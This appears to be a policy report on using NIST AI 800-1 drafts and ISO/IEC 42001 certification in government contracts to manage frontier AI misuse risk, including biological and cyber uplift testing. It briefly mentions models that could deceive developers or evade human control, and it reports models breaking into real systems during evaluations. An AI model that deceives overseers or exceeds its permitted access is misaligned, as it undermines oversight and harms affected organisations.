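The baseline for marginal risk shifts as new models are released, because NIST counts existing models among the tools that attackers already have. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, and each raises the risk by 10% over what was available before. Each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the total risk has grown to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework avoids this problem by comparing OpenAI's models with the tools available in 2021. An agency could do the same by writing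 a baseline date into the contract.

### The appendices on testing, biology and cyber

Appendix C sorts tests by how closely they resemble actual misuse. The closest use essentially the same task, such as an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system. A "safe proxy" replaces the dangerous part, for example by having people make a harmless biological agent with similar properties. Less similar tests cover single steps, need similar skills, or are simply easier than misuse. These categories would help in drafting contracts. A clause could require at least one safe-proxy test for each biological threat profile, so that a contractor could not rely on quizzes alone.

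Appendix D, on chemical and biological risk, gives the most detailed account of how to test whether a model helps novices. Its main method is the uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without the model. NIST considers these studies generally more reliable than having experts judge the model's answers, because they measure what people can actually do.

A good uplift study has enough participants to rule out a worrying effect, and their skills match those of the attackers in the threat profile. Researchers measure those skills with a preliminary test rather than self-ratings, and stop the groups from sharing information. Laboratory studies should last long enough for several attempts, since people often improve a lot after their first failures. NIST also suggests looking closely at the best performers, because a few novices who improve enormously could be a serious danger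 even if the average hardly changes. When tests conflict, developers can err on the side of caution.

The appendix also groups capabilities by how much legitimate use they have. Literature review has many legitimate uses, so basic identity checks and monitoring may be enough. For laboratory assistance, a developer might also verify that the user belongs to an institution. Help with spreading a harmful agent has very few legitimate uses, so developers may need to restrict access tightly.

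Appendix E gives similar guidance on cyberattacks. It distinguishes models that let attackers do more in the same time, succeed more often, or attempt attacks that were previously beyond them. Cyber skills are easier to test directly than biological ones, because evaluators can have a model attack vulnerable software in an isolated environment. Evaluators also often use puzzles from hacking competitions, but these are smaller and simpler than real systems, so they are mainly useful for comparing models. For very capable models, NIST suggests giving defenders access first, but warns that many organisations are slow to fix known flaws and that some old systems no longer receive fixes.

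These appendices would be very useful to an agency if they were binding, but they mostly describe what organisations "can" or "may" do. A contract clause that reads "should" as "shall" would therefore leave most of that advice optional. NIST also doesn't specify how much uplift is too much.

### Open models

Anyone can download an open model's weights, so its developer can't recall it and users can remove its safeguards. NIST applies the same seven objectives to open models but adapts some of the advice. The security objective applies only "if necessary", since guarding weights makes little sense once a company has published them. Before publishing the weights, developers can offer the model through their own service, where they can observe its effects and still withdraw it. Red teams should consider attackers with direct access to the weights.

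*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, comments on the first draft by Schuett, Williams and three colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), called for a firmer rule, that developers should choose not to publish the weights of a model more capable than all existing ones. NIST did not adopt this. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, reports that NIST adopted many of the Alliance's recommendations.

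### The thresholds NIST removed

Under Practice 2.1 of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the first public draft, a developer would identify a level of misuse risk it considered unacceptable, define a threshold for each threat profile and record the thresholds. The developer could choose any level, but an agency could at least have asked to see it. In the second draft, Practice 2.1 is about matching capabilities to safeguards, and thresholds no longer appear among the records. The list of main changes in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* doesn't mention their removal.

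Schuett and colleagues had asked NIST to change the thresholds rather than drop them. They distinguished risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm, from capability thresholds. They argued that risk estimates are still too unreliable to decide a release, but that tests can show more reliably whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Developers could, they said, use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. The second draft keeps the link between capabilities and safeguards, but does not recommend that developers commit in advance to a level at which the safeguards become compulsory.

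SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, wanted NIST to recognise that the ability to measure misuse risk is still limited, and to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. The second draft partly meets this request with a note that the state of the science may make some objectives hard to achieve fully. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) lists risk thresholds first among five requested changes, so the question of thresholds was still open when the second round of comments ended.

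Uncertainty about measurement is a fair reason for NIST not to set one number for every developer, but a much weaker reason not to ask each developer to write down its own.

### Which models and dangers are left out

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft. Several of their requests concerned the scope of the guidelines, which matters in a contract because a contractor will look there first for a reason not to comply.

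AI 800-1 applies to "dual-use foundation models", which have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. Schuett and colleagues estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models of roughly that size, and noted that it may be unclear which are dangerous enough to qualify. They suggested reserving the most extensive practices for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The second draft keeps the original definition, which covers models even if they have safeguards. A contractor therefore can't exempt its model by adding safeguards, but it could argue that the model was never dangerous enough to qualify. A contract clause that names the covered models would prevent that dispute.

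GovAI's researchers also wanted developers of the most capable models to adopt a safety framework and to prepare a safety case before release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. NIST did not add either one as a practice, so a developer could follow AI 800-1 closely and still have no single document that explains why a release is safe.

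*Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, from the policy institute IAPS, recommends testing models with the tools they could use, such as software and internet access. The second draft covers this at length. IAPS also wanted separate objectives for learning about misuse and responding to it, but NIST kept the two together.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's comments, *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, concern AI models trained on biological data. The center argued that one of these, the protein model ESM3, already met NIST's definition of a dual-use foundation model because its largest version has 98 billion parameters. NIST nonetheless left specialised chemical and biological models outside Appendix D. The center also asked NIST either to cover accidental misuse or to exclude it clearly, and a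 footnote in the second draft excludes accidental harm.

Loss of control is the largest omission for a frontier developer. The definition of a dual-use foundation model includes models that could evade human control through deception, but none of the seven objectives addresses that danger. This is because the tests follow from threat profiles, and each profile begins with a malicious person or group. A model that deceives its developer unprompted fits no profile, so the developer need not test for such deception. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from an institute that studies the danger of AI escaping human control, notes the need for future guidance on accidents and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend.

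A similar gap affects models that stay inside the company. NIST covers employees who steal or misuse a model, and suggests logging employees' interactions with the riskiest models. But the objectives don't require a company to consider what an unreleased model might do on its own when honest employees use it to write the company's software.

### Citing a draft in a contract

Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* has no later entry in its timeline, and NIST does not appear to have finalised, withdrawn or renumbered the document. Within days of the second draft's publication, the government rescinded the executive order that NIST had cited as a basis for it. The government has also twice renamed the institute that wrote the draft.

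An agency can still cite the draft if the clause identifies it clearly, for example as "NIST AI 800-1 2pd (January 2025)", because "NIST AI 800-1" alone could mean either draft or any final version. A clause can also still rely on the draft's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The definition came from the rescinded order, but the draft's glossary repeats it for the purposes of the guidelines.

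The draft also still needs copyediting. NIST warns that cross-references in the biological and cyber appendices may not match the main text, and both appendices refer to Appendix B by its title from the first draft. These inconsistencies are harmless in voluntary guidance but could cause disputes if a contract cited the draft. The agency can avoid this by copying the practices it wants into the contract and correcting them, since US government works have no copyright in the United States. The agency would then also have the text if NIST took the draft down.

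A contractor that clearly promises to follow the draft is bound by that promise, even though NIST published the draft to collect criticism, not to bind anyone. The draft's purpose is still a good reason to negotiate over individual practices before signing.

### Two later drafts on testing

NIST has since turned to guidance on running particular kinds of test. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft of AI 800-2, published on 30 January 2026. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software runs and scores. The draft covers choosing a benchmark that suits the evaluation's purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST expects good evaluation practices to help with purchasing decisions as well as research.

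An agency could require contractors to follow AI 800-2 whenever they report benchmark scores, which would make it harder to present a flattering score without explaining how they got it. The agency would still have to specify the benchmark and decide which score should stop a release. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. For biological weapons in particular, a benchmark measures the model's knowledge, but the agency wants to know what a person could do with the model.

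NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces SP 2400-801, a draft on that second question. NIST published the draft on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. Once the draft is final, a contract could require uplift studies that follow a published government method. Until then, an agency could write its own requirements from Appendix D of AI 800-1, such as a comparison group without the model and participants who match the attackers in the threat profile. The draft's number is outside the AI 800 series. If NIST is moving its AI guidance out of that series, a final AI 800-1 may appear under another number, and citations to it may need updating.

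In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also issued practices for handling incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction.

### The example contractor under AI 800-1

Suppose the civilian agency's contract cites the second draft by number and date, makes every practice, recommendation and record mandatory, and covers all the models the company develops.

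The example contractor has to write its threat profiles before it trains the new model. It would struggle to justify leaving out biological weapons, which NIST names as an example and covers in an appendix. It has to test for that danger more thoroughly than a quiz would, but it has no corresponding duty to test for loss of control.

If tests show that the model helps non-experts get closer to building a biological weapon, the contractor can still argue that the result is acceptable because a rival's model already on the market helps them nearly as much, so the marginal risk is small. A baseline date in the contract would defeat that argument. Even then, AI 800-1 sets no limit on acceptable risk, so the contractor compares the remaining risk with its own tolerance.

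The deployment rules have little effect before the contractor releases the model, but the security objective already applies. As long as the contractor relies on secrecy to keep the model from attackers, it has to protect the weights, restrict its staff's access, and adjust or halt development if it learns that the risk of theft has grown. The AI RMF has no duty this specific. A contractor with good enough security can still continue training, however, and Appendix B adds only that delaying development "may be appropriate" when no practical safeguard is sufficient.

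The contractor checks its own work, and independence is only one factor it weighs when choosing a red team. The agency is still better off than under the AI RMF if it has negotiated access to the records. An outside expert could then repeat the tests and compare the results with the contractor's account.

The January 2025 text binds the contractor until both sides agree to change it, whatever NIST publishes in the meantime. If the agency also wants a written threshold for each threat profile, it can follow the 2024 draft, but it should set the biological weapons threshold itself.

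## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, was the first international management-system standard for AI. It applies to any organisation that makes or uses AI products, from a hospital with one diagnostic tool to a frontier developer. Its main clauses use "shall", so a contract can make them binding without rewording.

ISO's product page, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), describes the standard as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". ISO charges 225 Swiss francs for the 51-page standard. Readers can also check the wording in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which reproduces the text unchanged as an Indian standard and is available in full on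 the Bureau's website. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* lists a European edition of the same text dated 2026, so a contract should cite "ISO/IEC 42001:2023" to prevent anyone from mistaking a reissue for a revision.

### Seven clauses and 38 controls

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. They follow a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting that ISO also uses in its standards for quality and information security.

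| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out what its AI systems are for, who has a stake in them and what those people require, then set the boundaries of the management system |
| 5. Leadership | Have top management adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria and objectives, assess and treat risks, assess impacts |
| 7. Support | Provide resources and competent staff, and keep documents under control |
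| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, repeat the assessments, check that the treatments work |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits, have top management review the system |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and their causes, and keep improving the system |

These clauses contain very little about particular dangers. Climate change is the only issue that clause 4 names for every organisation to consider. No clause requires a developer to consider whether biological weapons are relevant to its work.

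Annex A adds 38 controls, which are measures for dealing with risk:

| Group | Controls | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Writing and reviewing an AI policy |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Roles, and a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Records of data, tools, computing power and staff |
| Impacts | 4 | Effects on individuals and on society |
| Life cycle | 9 | Specifying, testing, deploying, monitoring and logging |
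| Data | 5 | Origin, quality and preparation |
| Information for others | 4 | User information, outside reports of harm, incidents |
| Use | 3 | Responsible use, in line with the intended purpose |
| Third parties | 3 | Dividing responsibility with suppliers and customers |

An organisation has to meet all seven clauses but can leave out controls if it gives reasons. Annex B explains how to carry out each control and contains most of the detail relevant to a frontier developer. ISO labels this annex "normative", a word it normally reserves for binding text, but the guidance uses "should", and an organisation doesn't have to justify ignoring it.

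### How an organisation decides which risks to accept

The organisation must first establish risk criteria that help it tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. ISO/IEC 42001 does not supply these criteria, and Map 1.5 of the AI RMF, on risk tolerance, likewise does not set a tolerance level. NIST pairs the two provisions in a crosswalk between the AI RMF and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001.

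Next, the organisation identifies risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". This is an odd starting point for catastrophic risk, because the organisation chooses the objectives. If a developer's objectives are accurate answers and satisfied customers, a pandemic that its chatbot helped someone start would hinder those objectives only indirectly. The analysis that follows is broader, since the organisation must assess each identified risk's possible consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. It must also assess the risk's realistic likelihood, where applicable. It then compares the results with its criteria and ranks the risks for treatment.

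To treat a risk, the organisation selects the controls it needs and compares them with Annex A to make sure it hasn't overlooked any. It can also add its own. For example, a developer could adopt a control under which it holds back any model that gives novices substantial help with a pathogen. That control would then be as much a part of its management system as anything in Annex A, but the standard doesn't require the developer to adopt it. Finally, designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks, and the standard sets no upper limit on the risks they may accept.

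The organisation writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. For example, a company that only uses other firms' models might exclude a control on acquiring training data because it doesn't train any models itself. An organisation may exclude a control if its own risk assessment found the control unnecessary, so a weak assessment can justify a short list of controls.

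Even so, this statement is probably the first document an agency should request. According to a note in the definitions, the statement has to reflect every identified risk and the controls for that risk. If a frontier developer's statement omits biological weapons, either the developer never identified the risk or the statement is defective, and the agency would want to know which. But the developer only has to make its controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", so the contract needs to give the agency the right to see them.

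### Assessing the impact on people and society

Biological misuse is most likely to come up in the AI system impact assessment. The organisation must determine how a system's deployment, intended use and "foreseeable misuse" could affect individuals and societies, and consider the results in its risk assessment. This makes it harder for a developer to ignore misuse as irrelevant to the company's objectives.

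Annex B recommends analysing how people could misuse a system to harm society, but its guidance is limited. Its examples are access to loans and insurance, election interference, deepfakes and bias in criminal justice. It mentions national security once, in a list of possible effects on government.

The timing of these assessments is also loose. An organisation carries them out at intervals it sets, or when someone proposes a significant change. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specifically require one before training a new model, whereas AI 800-1 recommends writing threat profiles at that point. But the process must cover the consequences of developing AI systems as well as providing or using them, so a company can't exclude an unreleased model entirely.

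Two companion guides explain the procedures in more detail, but they are advisory, and an organisation can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without following either. ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, covers topics such as leadership, roles and resources, and ISO/IEC 42001 refers to it for advice on how much risk to take. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, covers when to assess impacts, who should do it and what to record. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), has a clause on setting thresholds for "sensitive uses", those that can seriously harm people or societies. The organisation sets these thresholds, which apply to uses rather than to a model's capabilities. If it reserves full assessments for "high-risk" systems, it also decides which systems those are.

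The draft of ISO/IEC 42005 could narrow the duty to consider misuse. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as unintended use that results from the readily predictable behaviour of *intended users*. The definition comes from product safety, where the typical worry is a child swallowing part of a toy. A developer could argue that the definition excludes misuse by terrorists because they are not its intended users. That argument is weak for a chatbot open to the public and conflicts with Annex B's advice to analyse how "actors can misuse AI systems". But ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't define foreseeable misuse, so an agency should state in the contract that the term includes deliberate attacks.

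### The control on testing

Control A.6.2.4 covers verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it suits its purpose). The NIST crosswalk maps the control's guidance to both the AI RMF's safety evaluations (Measure 2.6) and the decision on whether development or deployment should proceed (Manage 1.1).

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation "shall define and document verification and validation measures" and specify criteria for their use. The requirement includes little else, and it does not prescribe any particular test or pass mark.

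Annex B suggests that the measures could include testing methods, test data that represent the intended use, release criteria, acceptable error rates, and a plan to evaluate the system's effects on people and society. It also allows for circumstances that excuse a poor result, such as blurred images for a vision system or background noise for speech recognition.

This advice suits systems that might do their job badly, such as a medical scanner, where a lower error rate is better. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model does something too well. For example, a model that gives advice on growing a pathogen is more dangerous if it makes fewer errors. A developer can include dangerous-capability tests among its measures, but the guidance won't help it choose or interpret them.

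The fifty-question quiz would satisfy the wording of A.6.2.4. An auditor could still fairly object to it under clause 6, which calls for risk assessments that produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". But ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't explain what makes such a test valid, so the auditor would have to rely on another source, such as NIST's appendix on uplift studies.

If a system can't meet the documented criteria, Annex B recommends that the organisation reconsider or manage deficiencies in the intended use, the performance requirements and its handling of the impacts. The organisation could therefore respond to a failed performance requirement by revising it.

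Control A.6.2.5, on deployment, is firmer. It requires the organisation to ensure that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". This is as close as the standard comes to a rule for holding back a release, and it would constrain a developer that had written down a serious threshold. But the developer decides which requirements are appropriate, and the control has no effect on a model that the developer keeps training but doesn't deploy.

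### What the text contains on frontier risks

| Subject | What ISO/IEC 42001 contains |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | A duty to assess foreseeable misuse, with no mention of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or of attackers using AI to break into computers |
| Dangerous-capability tests | None, only the general control on testing |
| Capability thresholds | None, only risk and release criteria that the organisation chooses |
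| Halting training | None |
| Theft of model weights | "Model stealing" as an example of a security threat, with no required level of protection |
| Loss of control | None, though the guidance covers human oversight and lists "controllability" as something to consider |

Researchers often use "model stealing" to mean copying a model's behaviour by sending it many questions, which doesn't require access to the weights, so the term may not cover theft of the weights themselves. Annex B recommends that organisations identify such threats but leaves the choice of defences to each organisation. For general security, the standard refers to ISO/IEC 27001, another management-system standard. The security objective in AI 800-1 is much stricter.

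Annex B suggests a plan for managing failures in systems already in operation. The plan might include returning to an earlier version of a system or turning off some of its features. The crosswalk matches the AI RMF's subcategory on deactivating systems only with general guidance on subjects such as intended use and user information. Annex B's example of new information that could change the plans for a system is that development may become too expensive.

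Like the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 is general by design, and it does not mandate particular technical approaches. It can still be useful to a frontier developer because it addresses how the organisation is run. *Understanding ISO 42001* (Manimbo, 2026) attributes many AI failures to unclear accountability, weak oversight and poor monitoring. Manimbo leads the AI and ISO work at Schellman, an audit firm, so he has a commercial interest in the standard, but the point is sound, because even an excellent threshold would not make a frontier developer safe if nobody were responsible for applying it.

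Manimbo slightly overstates the standard's requirements when he includes human oversight of higher-risk applications among them. The specific advice on oversight is in Annex B, so a company can conform without following it.

### What a buyer gets

An organisation that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 has duties that others can check. Top management must assign responsibility for keeping the AI management system in conformity with the standard and for reporting on its performance. Staff whose work affects AI performance must be competent, and the organisation must keep evidence of their competence, along with the results of its risk assessments, risk treatments and impact assessments. An agency with access to those records could find out what the organisation knew about a model and whether the designated managers had accepted the remaining risk.

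Clause 10 applies when a company breaks one of its own rules, for example by releasing a model without the approval its procedures require. The company must deal with the consequences, look for the cause, check whether similar failures exist, and review whether its fix worked. Internal auditors examine the management system at planned intervals, and top management reviews their findings. Control A.3.3 adds a process for reporting concerns, and the guidance recommends protecting the people who use it from reprisals.

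An agency can also use the company's management system to enforce a threshold that the agency writes itself. As Dhiman observes, ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. The company's AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and the standard defines a nonconformity as the failure to fulfil a requirement. If the contract bars releasing a model that gives novices meaningful help towards a biological weapon, and the management system covers that rule, a prohibited release is a nonconformity that the company must correct. The contract should state that the system must cover the rule, because clause 4 otherwise lets the company decide which customer requirements the system will address.

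### How the example contractor could conform with a lax threshold

Suppose the civilian agency has set no threshold of its own, and its contract requires the example contractor to conform to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for every model it develops, including the unreleased one.

The contractor must assess foreseeable misuse, and an assessment of a frontier model that left out biological weapons would be hard to defend. But the standard doesn't name that hazard, so the agency would be relying on the contractor's judgement or an auditor's knowledge of the field. Loss of control is easier to leave out, because it need not involve misuse.

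The contractor decides which test results are unacceptable. Suppose its criteria rule out a model only if untrained volunteers, with no other help, use it to complete every step of making a harmless stand-in for a weapon. In the tests, most volunteers complete most of the steps, but none completes them all. The contractor records the result and classes the risk as acceptable under its criteria. It adds a filter that refuses some biology questions, lists the filter in its statement of applicability, and has the designated manager accept the residual risk. The model meets the release criteria, and an internal audit confirms that everyone followed the procedure.

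The contractor has conformed at every step. Under OpenAI's "High" threshold, which requires only meaningful help, the same test result would probably hold back the release. Both companies could conform to ISO/IEC 42001.

If one volunteer had finished, the standard would have required the contractor to treat the risk, but not to stop training the model. The contractor could have used the same filter and the same signature as its treatment. It could also have loosened its criteria, but the standard requires planned changes and control over document versions, so its files would then show that it moved the limit after seeing the result. Those files could be damaging evidence if the contractor had told the agency that its limit was fixed.

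## Whether an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could replace review of a developer's framework

The example contractor's lax threshold could probably pass an audit, because the contractor conformed to ISO/IEC 42001 at every step. An agency that accepted the resulting certificate instead of reading the contractor's safety framework would never see the threshold. But auditors interview staff, examine records and come back every year, whereas a contracting officer may read the framework once, before signing the contract. Whether the certificate can replace the officer's review depends on what the auditors check, which parts of the company they visit and who receives their findings.

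### Two stages, then a visit every year

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. A company that wants a certificate hires and pays a certification body, usually a private firm. That body works under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of all management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. Clauses from both standards appear in the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses to assess certification bodies.

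The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the company's documents, including its AI policy and risk assessment, and judge whether the company is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch how people work and read records to find out whether the company does what its documents describe. They must check that the management system works and confirm that the company "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures".

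Auditors examine only a sample of the evidence, and their report must include a disclaimer about this. Suppose the example contractor has records of 40 safety evaluations, one of them defective, and an auditor picks five at random. The auditor has an 87.5% chance of missing the defective one. If four are defective, the chance of missing all four is still about 57%. A good auditor would start with the most capable model instead of picking at random, but only if that model is within the audit's scope.

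Auditors class each nonconformity as major or minor. Major ones cast doubt on whether the management system works, and the certification body must verify that the company has corrected them before granting a certificate. If it can't do so within six months of stage 2, it repeats that stage. For minor ones, it only has to accept the company's plan to correct them. The auditors may not propose solutions, since they would then be judging their own advice at the next visit. Someone who did not carry out the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.

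The certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return for a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, and the first must take place within twelve months of the certification decision. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole system, but the recertification audit in the third year covers all of it. Between audits, the company must report changes that could affect its ability to meet the standard, and the certification body can audit at short notice after a complaint or a major change.

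A company that seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements faces suspension, which makes its certificate temporarily invalid. If the failures affect only part of the company's work, the certification body removes that part from the certificate's scope and leaves the rest certified. An agency that checks only whether the certificate is valid would miss the reduction in scope.

### Who audits the auditors

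A firm can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without anyone having checked its competence. An accreditation body provides that check by examining the firm's procedures and staff, then formally recognising it as competent to audit against a particular standard. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) does this for ISO/IEC 42001. In March 2026, the British standards and certification company BSI announced that it had added ANAB's accreditation to those it already held from the British and Dutch accreditation bodies (BSI, 2026).

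An unaccredited certification firm may still do careful work, but a buyer has only the firm's own assurance of that. If a contract requires just "an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate", one from an unaccredited firm would qualify. The clause should therefore require a certificate from an accredited firm and name the accreditation bodies that the agency recognises.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets common rules for these audits (ISO, 2025). A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits under another name. It must calculate the audit time by a set method and may not outsource the audit.

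The minimum qualifications for an individual auditor are modest:

| Subject | Minimum under ISO/IEC 42006 |
|---|---|
| Education | Professional education or training at university level |
| Work experience | Four years in information technology or data protection, and one year related to AI systems |
| Training | 24 hours that include AI management-system audits |
| Auditing | Ten audit days or three management-system audits in the past five years |

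Lead auditors need more experience, but for up to two years after the year of publication, they may count three audits of information-security systems in place of three AI audits.

The audit team must also know about AI law, risk management, impact assessment, data quality, bias and information security. ISO does not list biological weapons or dangerous-capability tests among the required subjects. But the certification body must set further criteria for the client's technical field, and it can bring in outside experts to work alongside the auditors. It could therefore send a biologist to a frontier developer, though no rule specifically requires it to.

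A developer can also get a valid certificate without showing the auditors everything. Before the audit, it reports any records, source code or data that it can't show them. The certification body then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material, and if it can't, the audit has to wait. A developer might want to keep detailed results of biological tests from outsiders, so an agency should ask whether anything was withheld.

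### Which developers hold certificates

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it had an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and described itself as one of the first frontier developers to have one. Schellman, the audit firm that issued it, says it was the first firm ANAB accredited for the standard. ISO published its rules for AI auditors about six months after the certificate, so the first audit could not have followed their final text. Schellman should have had to follow the rules at later visits, depending on ANAB's transition timetable.

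Anthropic's announcement refers to "our AI management system" but doesn't state which products or activities the auditors examined. It directs readers to the company's trust centre for the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), created or renewed in October 2025, gives no scope either. On a help page about its commercial products, Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its credentials and refers users of its consumer products to another page. The certificate may cover only commercial products, or Anthropic may just have written the page for business customers.

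OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page displays an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge and describes a much broader management system, one that covers the company's models as well as its consumer and business products. The page describes OpenAI as both an AI producer and an AI provider. In ISO's terminology, an AI producer designs, develops and tests AI systems, so the management system should extend beyond running a finished chatbot. But the page doesn't name the certification body, and ISO/IEC 42001 is missing from both the audits in *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, and the list of ISO certifications on the *Trust Portal*. These omissions don't show that OpenAI lacks a certificate, since companies often update such pages at different times, but an officer should ask for the certificate itself.

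Amazon and Microsoft name the particular services their certificates cover. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate in November 2024 for Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe, and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. Microsoft has a certificate from the firm Mastermind for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. Auditors also examine Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat against the standard, according to Microsoft's documentation.

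IBM's certificate covers the management system behind its open-source Granite language models, according to Gauthier and Leist in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. A company can therefore have its model development certified as well as the services it sells. Other frontier developers may also hold certificates, and an agency should ask each bidder for its own.

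### What the scopes leave out

The scope statement is the line on a certificate that specifies which products, activities and sites the auditors covered. For catastrophic risk, an agency needs to know whether it includes training, tests for dangerous capabilities, and the company's internal use of models it hasn't released. The companies' published descriptions rarely settle this:

| Company | Published description | Training | Dangerous-capability tests | Internal use of unreleased models |
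|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Our AI management system" | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business products and models, as producer and provider | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| Amazon | Four named cloud services | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Microsoft | Named AI services | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| IBM | The management system for Granite models | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |

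A certificate can cover more than its scope names. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and to check that the company's risk assessment deals with outside services on which the certified system depends. An auditor of the example contractor's chatbot could therefore reasonably ask how the company trained and tested the model behind it.

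The next model is harder to reach this way because the chatbot doesn't run on it, so the auditor has little reason to treat the new model's training as part of the chatbot's system. If the certificate covers "the development and provision of the chatbot", the example contractor can keep the new model and its alarming test results out of the audit without misleading anyone. The auditor can ask for those results if the certificate instead covers "the development, evaluation and use of all general-purpose models".

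In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations. Whether this reflects on its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate depends on the certificate's scope. If it covered only commercial products, the auditors had no duty to examine those evaluations. If it covered evaluations of unreleased models, the next audit should look at how Anthropic found the cause and corrected it, but the incident alone would not prove that certification had failed, since auditors check only a sample and can't rule out every mistake.

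An agency can ask the certification body for the scope of a contractor's certification. The body must normally disclose it, although the contractor can ask for limits in exceptional cases, such as for security reasons. The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so the agency can check that the contractor has supplied the right one.

### Evidence from older certificates

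ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good studies of its effects to exist. The most similar standards are ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO 14001, on environmental management, which companies have used for decades.

David Levine and Michael Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. These results are encouraging for the companies' management but much less so for safety, which was not the standard's purpose. Comparing similar companies also can't fully rule out that better-run ones were more likely to adopt the standard.

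Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash's *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) compared ISO 14001-certified and uncertified American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. The certified facilities reduced their emissions more, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between facilities that joined and those that didn't. This is probably the best evidence that a management-system certificate can accompany a real reduction in harm, although ISO 14001 sets no emission limits.

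*Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann, 2011) found that among facilities certified to ISO 14001, those that implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that implemented it poorly. Both groups had the same certificate, so a buyer couldn't have used it to tell them apart.

These results apply only partly to frontier AI. Regulators measured emissions every year and had set legal limits for many of them, so a certified factory was managing a known problem against a known target. A frontier developer may go years without a catastrophe even if its safeguards are poor, and there is no agreed limit on how much a model may help someone build a weapon.

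The most relevant study concerns who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private firms that measured their pollution for the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a randomised trial of a different arrangement. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants in the treatment group, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. They later added bonuses for accuracy.

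Under the old arrangement, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors in the treatment group reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Because the trial changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much of the effect came from payment alone.

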